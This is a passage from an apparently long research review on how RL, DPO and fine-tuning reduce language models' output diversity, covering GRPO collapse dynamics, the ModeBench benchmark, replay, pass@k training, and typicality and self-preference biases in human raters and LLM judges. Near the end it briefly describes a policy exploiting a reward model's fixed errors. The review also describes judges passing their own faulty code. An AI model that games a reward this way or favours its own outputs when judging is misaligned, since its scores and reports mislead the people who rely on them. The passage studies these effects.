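The remaining sum is the KL divergence between π and π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so π* is the optimum. For any two answers,

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β).

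*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) points out that if two answers have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the answers keep their starting ratio. Suppose a model starts by giving one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 60% of the time. At the optimum with β = 0.5, these shares become 62%, 21% and 17%. With β = 0.1, the wrong answer almost disappears and the correct ones reach 75% and 25%, so their ratio is three to one in both cases, as it was at the start.

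The penalty preserves variety among correct answers but doesn't create any. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* for a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that chooses among several equally good options and one bad one. With the penalty, the good options end training in the same proportions to one another as they started, so a model that initially favors a few of them still favors those few afterwards.

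### How a small lead grows

Real training approaches its optimum in small steps, and developers often leave out the penalty. Sinha and colleagues analyse the steps without it. If two answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂ and rewards r₁ and r₂, and r̄ is the model's current average reward, then log(p₁ / p₂) changes at the rate

p₁(r₁ − r̄) − p₂(r₂ − r̄).

Each answer's advantage over the average is multiplied by its own probability, because the algorithm can reinforce an answer only when the model samples it. In the example above, the average reward starts at 0.4, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.6. But the algorithm reinforces the more likely one three times as often, so the rate is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12. Because the rate is positive, the lead grows, and a larger lead grows faster. Under the equation, the ratio passes 6 to 1 at 82% accuracy and reaches about 24 to 1 at 99%, whereas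 the penalised optimum would have kept it at 3 to 1.

Dang and colleagues prove that without the penalty, GRPO ends up with a single option even when several are equally good, because whichever one gets ahead by chance early on keeps gaining at the expense of the others. The loss is also hard to reverse. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) shows that as a solution's probability falls towards zero, so do the chance of sampling it and the expected size of its update. When the algorithm samples a group of 16 answers per prompt, a solution with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% in fewer than 2%.

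Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their equation holds whatever the KL penalty. The penalty adds a term that lowers the probability of any answer that has become more likely than it was at the start of training, and this term strengthens as the answer's probability rises. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested this with 100 possible actions, half of which were rewarded and formed two separate regions. GRPO kept both regions at every positive penalty strength they tried. The collapse is therefore a risk of training with a weak penalty or none, not an unavoidable result of maximising reward.

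*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes collapse to "reverse" KL divergence. It describes reward maximisation as minimising this divergence from the model to a target distribution that favours high rewards. Reverse KL penalises a model only slightly for omitting an answer the target makes likely, so a model that can't match the target tends to settle on one of its peaks. This doesn't explain why a model would collapse onto one of several answers that share the highest reward, since the target gives those answers equal probability and a model that matched it would keep them all. Li and colleagues add a term to GRPO that pulls the model's probabilities towards the rewards in each group. On hard optimisation puzzles, this raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9%, which is encouraging but only indirect evidence about variety.

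Sinha and colleagues counter the feedback directly by dividing each reward by how often the answer appeared in its group. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one region, even with a bonus for randomness. The corrected version covered all four and reduced the distance to the ideal distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The improvement was smaller in four dimensions, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The correction also has a drawback when rewards are graded. Its target probabilities are proportional to reward, so an answer with half the reward of another still appears half as often.

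### ModeBench: counting kinds of correct solution

To measure the effect in language models, researchers must decide when two correct answers are really different. Counting different words mistakes a rephrasing for a new idea, and a model judge adds its own errors. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid both problems with ModeBench, a benchmark of problems that each have several correct solutions. A program checks every answer and also identifies which kind of solution it is. The five domains define a kind of solution differently:

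| Domain | Task | What makes two solutions different | Average number of known solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Fill in missing colours so that no linked points match | A different set of colours | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | A different calculation, ignoring the order of terms | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a one-line function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | Different divisors returned | 229 |
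| MathIR | Choose algebraic steps that solve an equation | Different intermediate equations | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that satisfy dietary limits | A different set of ingredients | 18.2 |

These figures are for the easiest of five difficulty levels. Each level has 384 training problems and 128 test problems per domain.

d'Aliberti and colleagues reject pass@K and distinct@K (the expected number of different correct solutions in K samples) as measures of variety because both also rise with accuracy. Suppose one model is right 20% of the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over four solutions, while another is always right but gives one solution 90% of the time and a second solution 10%. The second model's correct answers are much less varied, yet it has the higher pass@8 (100% against 83%) and the higher distinct@8 (1.57 against 1.35).

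Their own measure, pairwise correct-mode diversity or PCMD, considers only the correct answers. If q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c, then

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c².

PCMD is the probability that two correct answers, drawn at random, use different solutions. It is 0.75 for the less accurate model and 0.18 for the accurate one. The reciprocal of 1 − PCMD is an "effective number" of solutions, which is 4 for the first model and 1.2 for the second. PCMD is defined only for prompts that a model answers correctly at least twice, so the scores of two models with different accuracy may be based on different prompts.

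The researchers trained three small open models, with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, for eight passes over the training problems. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and repeated the runs with five random seeds. They trained the largest, Qwen2.5-3B, with three algorithms in all five domains and compared variety before and after. Besides GRPO, they used Dr. GRPO, which scales the rewards differently, and MaxRL, which gives successes more weight when they are rare. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the Python domain, the number of test problems the model could solve in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

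This narrowing happened while the models were learning, and under Dr. GRPO the share of correct answers rose for every combination of model and domain. Total distinct@8 could rise despite the loss of alternatives, because gains in accuracy outweighed it. PCMD was designed to prevent this error. For the smallest model, trained with Dr. GRPO, sampling at temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 didn't bring the alternatives back, and PCMD never rose above about 0.02 in any domain where the researchers could measure it. After 50% more training passes, the model's average PCMD was still only 0.013.

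### Accurate frontier models with few solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven much stronger models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On the three easiest levels these models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, with a mean PCMD of 0.232. The most diverse model with under 2 billion parameters scored 0.570. However, it answered only 27.3% of its prompts, so its PCMD comes from a smaller and probably easier set. The comparison shows that high accuracy and low variety can coexist, but it can't tell us how much variety the larger models would have had with different training.

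GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct. Two answers to the same problem used the same colouring 95.1% of the time, compared with about 19% if the answers had been spread evenly over the known solutions. When the researchers drew 512 answers to each problem in another set, the model found between one and four different Python solutions per problem on average, although hundreds existed.

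The researchers had no access to these models before reinforcement learning, so they can't say which stage of training made the models' answers less varied. When the researchers removed hints from the prompt about how to solve the algebra problems, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced more kinds of solution, but small trained models did not. Some of the apparent collapse in commercial models may therefore be a response to one particular prompt.

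### Replay: practising every solution equally

If solutions disappear because the model stops sampling them, an algorithm could store them and keep training the model on them. d'Aliberti and colleagues call this replay. The first time the model finds a new kind of correct solution to a training problem, the algorithm stores that answer, keeping up to 16 per problem. At each later update, it also trains the model to reproduce all the stored answers to one problem, weighting them equally however often the model originally found each one. The reward for a correct answer doesn't change.

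Replay raised both accuracy and variety on test problems that were not in the store. Adding it to Dr. GRPO raised average pass@8 by 28 to 44 percentage points across the three models, and PCMD by 0.13 to 0.29. Adding it to MaxRL raised pass@8 by 13 to 31 points and PCMD by 0.05 to 0.30. The variety also helped when the researchers removed an option, such as a colour or an ingredient. On the graph task, adding replay to Dr. GRPO made a set of four correct answers 20 percentage points more likely to include one that still worked after the removal.

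Two further tests on the smallest model help explain the gains. Storing only the first correct solution to each problem raised PCMD from 0.004 to 0.218, and storing every kind of correct solution raised it to 0.372. Storing the first solution therefore accounts for more than half the effect. The researchers also compared practising every solution equally with practising each in proportion to how often the model found it. Equal practice produced about 0.3 more kinds of solution per problem in eight answers, with no detectable difference in accuracy. This is the most direct evidence for the feedback account, because the two versions had the same rewards and differed only in whether frequent solutions got more practice.

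The gains in accuracy need more caution because some of the ordinary runs were failing badly, and a failed run is easier to improve on than a good one. GRPO-type algorithms learn nothing from a group in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and 98.5% of the smallest model's groups in the Python domain were like this. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, MaxRL's accuracy on algebra fell to zero, while the version with replay reached a pass@8 of 74%. Replay still helped in the six comparisons where the ordinary run started with some success and had a reasonable share of groups containing both right and wrong answers. In these, it raised pass@8 by 25 points and PCMD by 0.14 on average.

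Replay helped less on problems that the researchers hadn't designed for the purpose. On programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, it raised the share of correct training samples by only 1.4 percentage points. On AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO reduced pass@32 from 87.5% to 76.7% and replay restored it to 85.0%. But MaxRL also reached 85.0% without replay, so changing the algorithm can sometimes work as well as adding replay.

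### Training on pass@1 and on pass@k

Another approach, pass@k training, changes the target by rewarding a set of k answers if at least one is correct. A wrong answer can therefore be rewarded when another answer in the set is correct.

For a single question with a known right answer, training on pass@k does less for variety than it might seem. If s is the chance that one answer is correct, the slope of pass@k is k(1 − s)^(k − 1) times that of pass@1, so both targets push the model in the same direction but with different strength. With k = 8, the push is almost four times as strong on a question the model solves 10% of the time, and one sixteenth as strong on one it solves half the time. In the simple model of the feedback described earlier, the strength of the push changes only how fast the model learns, so a lead would have grown by the same amount under either target by the time the model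 reached a given accuracy. Pass@k training can preserve alternatives by pushing less on questions the model already solves. It can also encourage hedging when the model is unsure which answer is right.

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, tested the change of target in a fairly clean experiment. They trained Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16 answers per problem, with k set to 1, 2, 4 or 8, and repeated each run three times. They used three kinds of task. The first was mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. The second was programming, where they trained on one set of problems and tested on another. The third was an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual reasoning puzzles that were very hard for these small models.

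| Model and task | pass@1 after training on pass@1 | pass@1 after training on pass@8 | pass@16 after training on pass@1 | pass@16 after training on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, code | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
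| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On mathematics and code, training on pass@8 instead of pass@1 lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 4 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. A developer who chose between these models by pass@1 would therefore discard the one with better coverage. There was no such trade-off on the puzzles, where training on pass@8 did much better on both measures. Training on pass@1 stalled there because the model hardly ever found a correct answer to learn from. Walder and Karkhanis also tried switching from k = 8 to k = 1 after 1,500 steps, which improved pass@k at every larger k without lowering pass@1.

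*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on a collection of logic and number puzzles. Qwen2.5-7B scored 12.9% on pass@1 and 21.3% on pass@k after ordinary training, and 17.9% and 29.8% after pass@k training. A further stage of pass@1 training raised these scores to 30.8% and 40.6%, but much of the gain came from one category, cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. The differences were much smaller for the 32-billion-parameter version, which scored 45.2% and 56.0% after ordinary training and 44.5% and 57.4% after pass@k training.

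Chen and colleagues also took two measurements of variety, which pass@k scores don't measure directly. On maze problems, the wrong answers became more varied during pass@k training but not during pass@1 training. On puzzles, pass@1 training reduced the randomness of the model's choices to a low level, while pass@k training kept it fairly high. Rewarding some wrong answers at random made performance worse, so the gains didn't come simply from leniency about mistakes. More varied wrong answers are useful when a model doesn't know the solution, but they aren't evidence that it knows more than one correct solution. Researchers also dispute whether a higher pass@k shows greater ability.

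### Training on preferences

Where no program can check the answers, as in conversation and creative writing, developers train on people's preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model, but it does use the formula for the KL-regularised optimum derived above. Both methods therefore magnify any difference in reward when β is small.

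In the 60/40 example, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(0.6 / 0.4), so the optimum multiplies the starting odds of A by 1.5^(1/β). If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, A's share at the optimum is 60% with β = 1, which matches the split in preferences, but it rises to 88% with β = 0.2 and 98% with β = 0.1. This narrowing occurs at the optimum itself, without feedback from sampling. A small β would also magnify any typicality bias in the data.

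The best-known early experiment on this question is by Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF reduced the diversity of outputs compared with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The experiment showed that RLHF as a whole narrows a model's outputs, but it couldn't isolate the cause because the two methods differ in their data, their objective and whether the model learns from its own samples. More recent work compares preference methods with one another. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO (the algorithm commonly used in RLHF), DPO and two related methods on five criteria, including diversity. Its main findings concern the other four criteria. For example, DPO and KTO did best on factual accuracy, and PPO and DPO did best on safety.

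A cleaner test would train copies of one model on the same preference pairs, vary only β, and measure variety on a fixed set of prompts. The ModeBench team ran a similar test with verifiable rewards, training the smallest model with Dr. GRPO at six strengths of KL penalty. On PantryPlan, the starting model had a PCMD of 0.91, and training with the strongest penalty kept it high, at 0.93, with a pass@8 of 83%. On the algebra problems, the same penalty left PCMD at 0.10 and pass@8 at 21%, compared with a pass@8 of 82% for replay. The penalty worked well where the starting model was already varied and accurate, as expected from the formula for the optimum.

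### Separating the score, the optimiser and the data

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers less varied, even without a reward or feedback from the model's own samples. Dang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B to imitate solutions to 30,000 rephrased mathematics problems, making ten passes over the data, and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. As training went on, the sampled solutions contained fewer different final answers and fewer different sequences of arithmetic, and they became more alike in meaning. Dang and colleagues suggest that the cause is overfitting, in which a model becomes too confident in the patterns of its training examples.

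Selecting a model by its score can still make this narrowing worse. During the same kind of training, pass@1 kept rising after pass@32 had peaked, so a developer who picked the saved version with the best pass@1 would pick one of the narrower ones. Developers can also combine saved versions instead of picking one. When Dang and colleagues averaged the parameters of an early version and a late one, the combined model had better pass@1 than the late version and better coverage than the early one.

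The training objective can also favour narrowness directly, even when every correct answer is equally good. Nicolicioiu and colleagues study a self-distillation method in which a copy of the model is shown one correct answer and then guides the original model token by token. This guidance favours answers similar to the one shown, which is more likely to be common than rare. They prove that the method's optimum can itself be narrower than the starting model. In their test with 100 actions, the method collapsed onto one of the two rewarded regions at every penalty strength, whereas GRPO with a penalty kept both. On a path-finding task, a small model trained with self-distillation did well on its first attempt, but extra attempts solved few additional problems. It also failed completely on a version of the task that removed some of the easy routes.

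Narrowing has no single cause, but the controlled comparisons separate several. Walder and Karkhanis changed only the target and got different coverage, which suggests that the score is one cause. The ModeBench team kept the reward and changed how often the model trained on each solution, which suggests that the optimiser is another. Dang and colleagues found narrowing with neither a reward nor sampling, which leaves the examples and the amount of training on them as possible causes. Their experiment doesn't separate those two, because it varied the length of training but not the variety of the examples.

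Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, on tasks where a program can check the answer. Companies change the data, the objective and the algorithm at once between commercial models. To find out which change made a particular model's answers less varied, researchers would need saved versions of the model from before and after each stage of training.

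## Tests of human raters and model judges

Training a model to raise its score moves it towards the answers that graders rate highest. A score given to each response separately therefore favours typical answers only if the graders do. Researchers have tested whether human raters and model judges favour them.

### Do people prefer familiar text?

Zhang and colleagues, who named typicality bias, estimated its size from existing ratings. They assumed that a rating is the sum of an answer's real usefulness, its typicality multiplied by a weight α, and noise. They measured typicality as the probability that a base model (a text predictor with no assistant training) gives to the answer. If α is positive, raters give higher marks to the more predictable of two equally useful answers.

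To keep accuracy out of the estimate, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness separately from its overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and fitted

P(answer 1 gets the higher helpfulness rating) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))),

where ℓ is an answer's average log probability per token. They found an α of 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Under the fitted formula, an answer that is one standard deviation more typical than its rival gets the higher rating about 59% of the time. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49. A gap of one standard deviation then gave the more typical answer a 64% chance, because the gaps in typicality were about twice as wide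 in the larger set.

A lean of this size can have a large effect after training. If a reward model learned it exactly, the optimum with a drift penalty of strength β would multiply the more typical answer's starting odds by 1.42^(1/β), which is about 6 with β = 0.2 and 33 with β = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues show more generally that the optimum raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. However, their derivation uses the log probability of a whole answer, while their estimate of α, 0.57, uses the average per token, so putting it straight into the formula would greatly overstate the effect on long answers.

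It is less certain that the lean is a bias, because two answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, organisation or completeness. Base models give low probability to typos, broken grammar and pointless digressions, which raters have good reason to mark down. The regression adjusts for correctness but not for clarity or length, so α probably combines raters' preference for familiar text with their preference for qualities that accompany it.

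In a broader test, Zhang and colleagues used five base models and 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for summaries that people had compared, at 51.6% to 56.4%. This test didn't hold correctness fixed, so part of the agreement may arise because good answers are more probable than bad ones.

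People's preference for predictable text also looks weak in fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 human and 100 AI stories on eleven qualities and compared them with each story's perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts the text well. The strongest correlations with people's ratings were −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration.

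If human raters or model judges prefer typical answers, a per-response score favors those answers whatever the reason for the preference. The reason does affect whether this is a problem, because a score should reward clear answers over garbled ones.

### Judges and the text they find predictable

Model judges often overrate their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) asked whether predictability could explain this. They had eight models judge pairs of answers from 33,000 conversations on Arena's site, for which people had already chosen the better answer. GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference. When people had preferred its answer, it agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they had preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. Its bias score is the difference between these two rates, 0.520.

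This score doesn't separate self-preference from sensible guessing. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so a judge that can't tell which answer is better will usually be right if it picks GPT-4's. Any judge that guessed this way would show a similar gap, even one from another company.

Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six judges in this analysis chose the more predictable answer more often than people did. The pattern was much the same whether or not one of the answers was the judge's own. They conclude that judges favour familiar text, and that a judge's own text is usually the most familiar to it. They couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so the analysis leaves out the model with the largest bias. In a later test, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more strongly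 than people did.

Other work suggests that predictability is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges compare exam answers written in different languages. For M-Prometheus-14B, a multilingual judge, the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when its rival was in Chinese.

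Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found self-preference even where style should be irrelevant. Their judges checked answers against a rubric, a list of separate requirements. A program could verify each requirement, such as whether a piece of code passed a certain test. The researchers counted how often a judge passed an item that the answer had failed, then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Using a ratio corrects for judges that are lenient with every model.

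On code, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, although 97% of its verdicts were right, so such errors were rare. The other judges' ratios on code ranged from 0.83 to 5.97. On a test of following instructions, most ratios were close to 1, and only two were clearly higher. A preference for predictable prose seems unlikely to make a judge pass its own faulty code. A model that misunderstood a problem when solving it may well misunderstand it again when judging the solution. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference is related to a judge's ability to recognise its own output, which is a rival explanation to predictability.

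Self-preference of either kind can change rankings. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with partly subjective rubrics, it shifted scores by up to 10 points. Not every judge showed it, and Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more strictly than those of unrelated models. A majority vote of five judges from different companies reduced self-preference in the instruction-following test but didn't eliminate it.

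A panel of model judges can't remove a bias that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that model judges' ratings of wordiness correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. If the judges also all give higher scores to some common style of AI writing, adding more judges would make the overall score steadier but leave it just as biased.

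A self-preferring judge scores answers partly by how closely they resemble what it would have written, rather than only by how much people would like them. This need not reward a model for repeating its own most typical answer, but if many developers rely on the same judge, their models' answers could become more similar.

### Does training teach judges to like predictable stories?

These studies examine finished models, so they can't show where a judge's preferences come from. The training that makes a model write more predictably might also teach it, as a judge, to reward predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (September 2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, chosen because their developers had released a saved version after each training stage.

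Each of the seven versions wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. To measure how predictable a story was, the researchers averaged the surprise of its tokens, the negative logarithm of the probability a base model gave each one. Each version also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, recorded the probability that the judge would choose each story as "better", and estimated how that probability changed with predictability at equal length.

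| Version | Surprise of its stories to the other family's base model | As a judge, lean towards the more predictable story in an average pair |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 1.915 per token | 2.3 points |
| OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning | 9.2% lower than base | 1.9 points |
| OLMo-2 after DPO | 7.0% lower | 2.6 points |
| OLMo-2 final | 7.7% lower | 2.8 points |
| Zephyr base | 2.105 per token | −0.8 points |
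| Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning | 24.9% lower | −0.8 points |
| Zephyr after DPO (final) | 24.0% lower | −2.5 points |

The stories became clearly more predictable, mostly during supervised fine-tuning. The models' judgments barely shifted towards predictable stories. OLMo-2's preference for them grew by half a point in total, and Zephyr's judgments moved slightly towards less predictable ones. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten prompts. The one-sided 95% upper limit on growth in the preference is 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differ most in predictability.

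This result weakens the claim that post-training increases model judges' bias toward predictable text, but it doesn't show that they have no such bias. OLMo-2's bias was already present in the base model, where it was the only one of the seven with an interval that excluded zero, and the data don't rule out that post-training doubled it. The experiment also doesn't test self-preference, because no judge evaluated stories by its own family. The models in both families are much smaller than the judges used for current rankings. Even a constant bias of two or three points would make scores favour the more predictable of two equally good stories.

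Each pair also set a story from one training stage against a story from another, so a judge that appeared to favor unpredictable stories might have been favoring stories from later stages. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to remove this difference by generating the stories with a single version of Zephyr. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable in 19 of 20 pairs, but some no longer made sense. In one, a character says that a river on a map vanished centuries ago and then asks why it is missing from the map. Selecting naturally unusual stories also brought in broken ones.

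The two researchers read eight of these pairs without knowing which story was which, and they preferred the more predictable story in six. They never ran a judge on the pairs, because a judge that shared their preference might have been choosing the better stories. Zhang and colleagues' estimate for people has the same problem, since some unpredictable answers get low marks because they are worse.

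Training did change how the judges assessed creativity. When asked which story was "more creative", both base models could tell a story from a copy with its words in random order, but every trained version failed this check. Zephyr after supervised fine-tuning chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. All the versions passed when asked which story was "better". Training also strengthened the preference for longer stories in both families under the "creative" wording. Asking a small trained judge which story is more creative therefore risks rewarding length or nonsense more than it risks rewarding predictability.

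### Judges and people reading the same texts

Model judges and people show larger differences when they assess the same work. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by models trained to reason at length with stories by models without that training. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs and gave 55.2% of their votes to the reasoning model. The model judge chose the reasoning model in 59 of 60 pairs (98.3%).

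| Comparison | People's votes for the reasoning model | Judge's choices for the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning length) vs GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) vs GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 vs DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |

The model judge combined several model configurations and used examples of earlier human ratings. Its scores reached a correlation of 0.644 with readers' ratings on stories held back for testing, but its preference partly tracked sentence length.

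The two figures aren't quite comparable, since one counts pairs and the other counts individual votes. The judge gave each story marks out of 5, and the researchers counted the higher average as a win, so an average lead of only 0.41 points produced wins in nearly every pair. The difference in counting can't explain the whole gap, though, because if seven independent readers each chose the reasoning model 55.2% of the time, their majority would choose it in only about 61% of pairs.

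The evidence from people is also weak. The readers agreed barely more than chance would predict, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). In all three comparisons, the margin of error includes an even split. The judge gave a nearly unanimous verdict where readers were divided. This doesn't show that the judge favoured typicality, because the study didn't measure whether the reasoning models' stories were more typical.

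This can make a score penalize variety much more heavily, even when the judge and most people prefer the same answer. On the 60/40 prompt, when people are the graders, a model that samples in proportion to demand scores eight points lower than one that always answers A. With a judge that always approves of A and never of B, the model that always answers A scores 100% and the sampler scores 60%, a gap of forty points. In a ranking, the reasoning models would be 36 Elo points ahead based on the votes in the story study, but about 700 ahead based on the judge's verdicts.

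Tutone and colleagues found a different problem when they had a model judge rate their 200 stories. People rated the human and AI stories about equally good, and their ratings differed significantly on only two of the eleven qualities. The judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven. It gave every AI story full marks for creativity, originality and four other qualities, although the stories came from five different models. On those six qualities, its scores could not reward a model for writing varied stories or penalise it for repeating one.

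The judge's marks for every quality also fell as perplexity rose. The correlation was moderate for originality and novelty, where one might expect marks to rise with perplexity. Part of this pattern may only reflect the judge's preference for AI stories, since AI writing tends to be predictable to language models. For human stories, the judge's marks for surprise were almost unrelated to people's marks (a rank correlation of 0.01).

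Researchers can ask people to reward originality directly. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a test set of 1,800 pairs of creative texts in English and Chinese. Trained annotators gave 3 points to creative work and 2 to work that was competent but predictable. The researchers removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length. Fourteen general-purpose model judges agreed with the annotators on 53.9% of pairs, and four standard reward models agreed on 52.7%. Guessing would give 50%.

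The reward-model average is approximate, because two of the four models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. One reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing scored 81.8% in English, but two others of that type scored only 56.8% and 62.5%. Most of these graders would barely reward a model for writing something original. A judge that favoured the predictable text would score well below 50%, so near-chance agreement isn't evidence that they penalise originality either.

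Model judges can do better if developers adapt them to a task. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 105 annotators, all with experience of writing AI papers, to compare drafts of literature reviews in their own fields. They warned the annotators in the guidelines not to be impressed by fluent prose or generic ideas for future work. Across about 3,000 judgments, the annotators clearly preferred drafts by people, and AI drafts won only 208 of 904 decisive comparisons with human ones.

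The rankings from ordinary model judges correlated with the experts' rankings at about 0.47. The judges did especially badly on structure and on suggestions for research, where a good review has to go beyond the standard points. When the researchers gave a judge examples of expert preferences, the correlation rose to 0.79 for overall usefulness, about as high as the agreement between experts. The mismatch can therefore be reduced, at least on a specialised task where expert labels are available.

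A model judge's agreement with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. Across the four qualities rated, the judge's correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers. Any one crowdworker's ratings predicted the average of the others' with a correlation of about 0.62, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did.

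Only the experts saw one another's scores before a second round, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a judge that closely matches one group may not match the people who will use a model. The same caution applies to typicality bias, because the HelpSteer raters and the *Beyond Correctness* annotators followed different instructions and might well disagree about how much to value originality.

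### Answers that people rate equally or disagree about

Most datasets have only a few ratings per answer, too few to distinguish an answer that everyone finds fairly good from one that some people love and others hate. Jiang and colleagues, who also measured how similar models' answers are, collected 25 ratings for each answer and each pair of answers. People rated 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts on a scale from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. They also compared ten pairs of answers per prompt, which gave another 12,500 judgments.

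Jiang and colleagues compared people's average ratings with the scores of six reward models and four model judges, and with perplexities from 56 language models. Agreement fell substantially when they repeated the comparison on answers that people had rated about equally, and on those on which people disagreed most. They conclude that current methods fail to identify when several answers are equally good.

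The fall in correlation doesn't establish this, because correlations fall whenever the range of quality narrows. Let s be the standard deviation of people's average ratings and e the standard deviation of a judge's errors. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the correlation between the judge and people is

r = s / √(s² + e²).

If the ratings have a standard deviation of s = 1 and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of e = 1.73, the correlation between the judge's scores and the ratings is r = 0.50. If we keep only answers whose ratings are closer together, with s = 0.5, r drops to 0.28 even though the judge's errors are the same size.

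Selecting answers on which people disagree has a similar effect. If ratings for an answer are spread across the whole scale, their average tends to lie near the middle, so the averages in this subset span a narrower range. They are also less certain. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of 0.1, but with a standard deviation of 1.5 the standard error is 0.3. This noise lowers the correlation however good the judge is.

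Jiang and colleagues got similar results with other ways of choosing the subsets, but any method that selects answers of similar quality narrows the range of scores. A better test would compare the size of the judges' errors inside and outside each subset. Another would split the 25 raters into two groups and correlate their averages. If the two averages correlated on the similar answers but the judges' scores correlated with neither, the judges would be missing something that people can detect.

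The concern about training still holds despite this objection. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so its errors don't average out as they can across many different raters. If people rate a hundred answers equally, the reward model's errors still rank them, and a model trained without a penalty for drift scores highest by always giving the answer with the largest error in its favour. These fixed errors are enough to cause collapse even if the reward model doesn't systematically score typical text higher, although the answer they favour may not be typical.

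### One reply to 805 prompts

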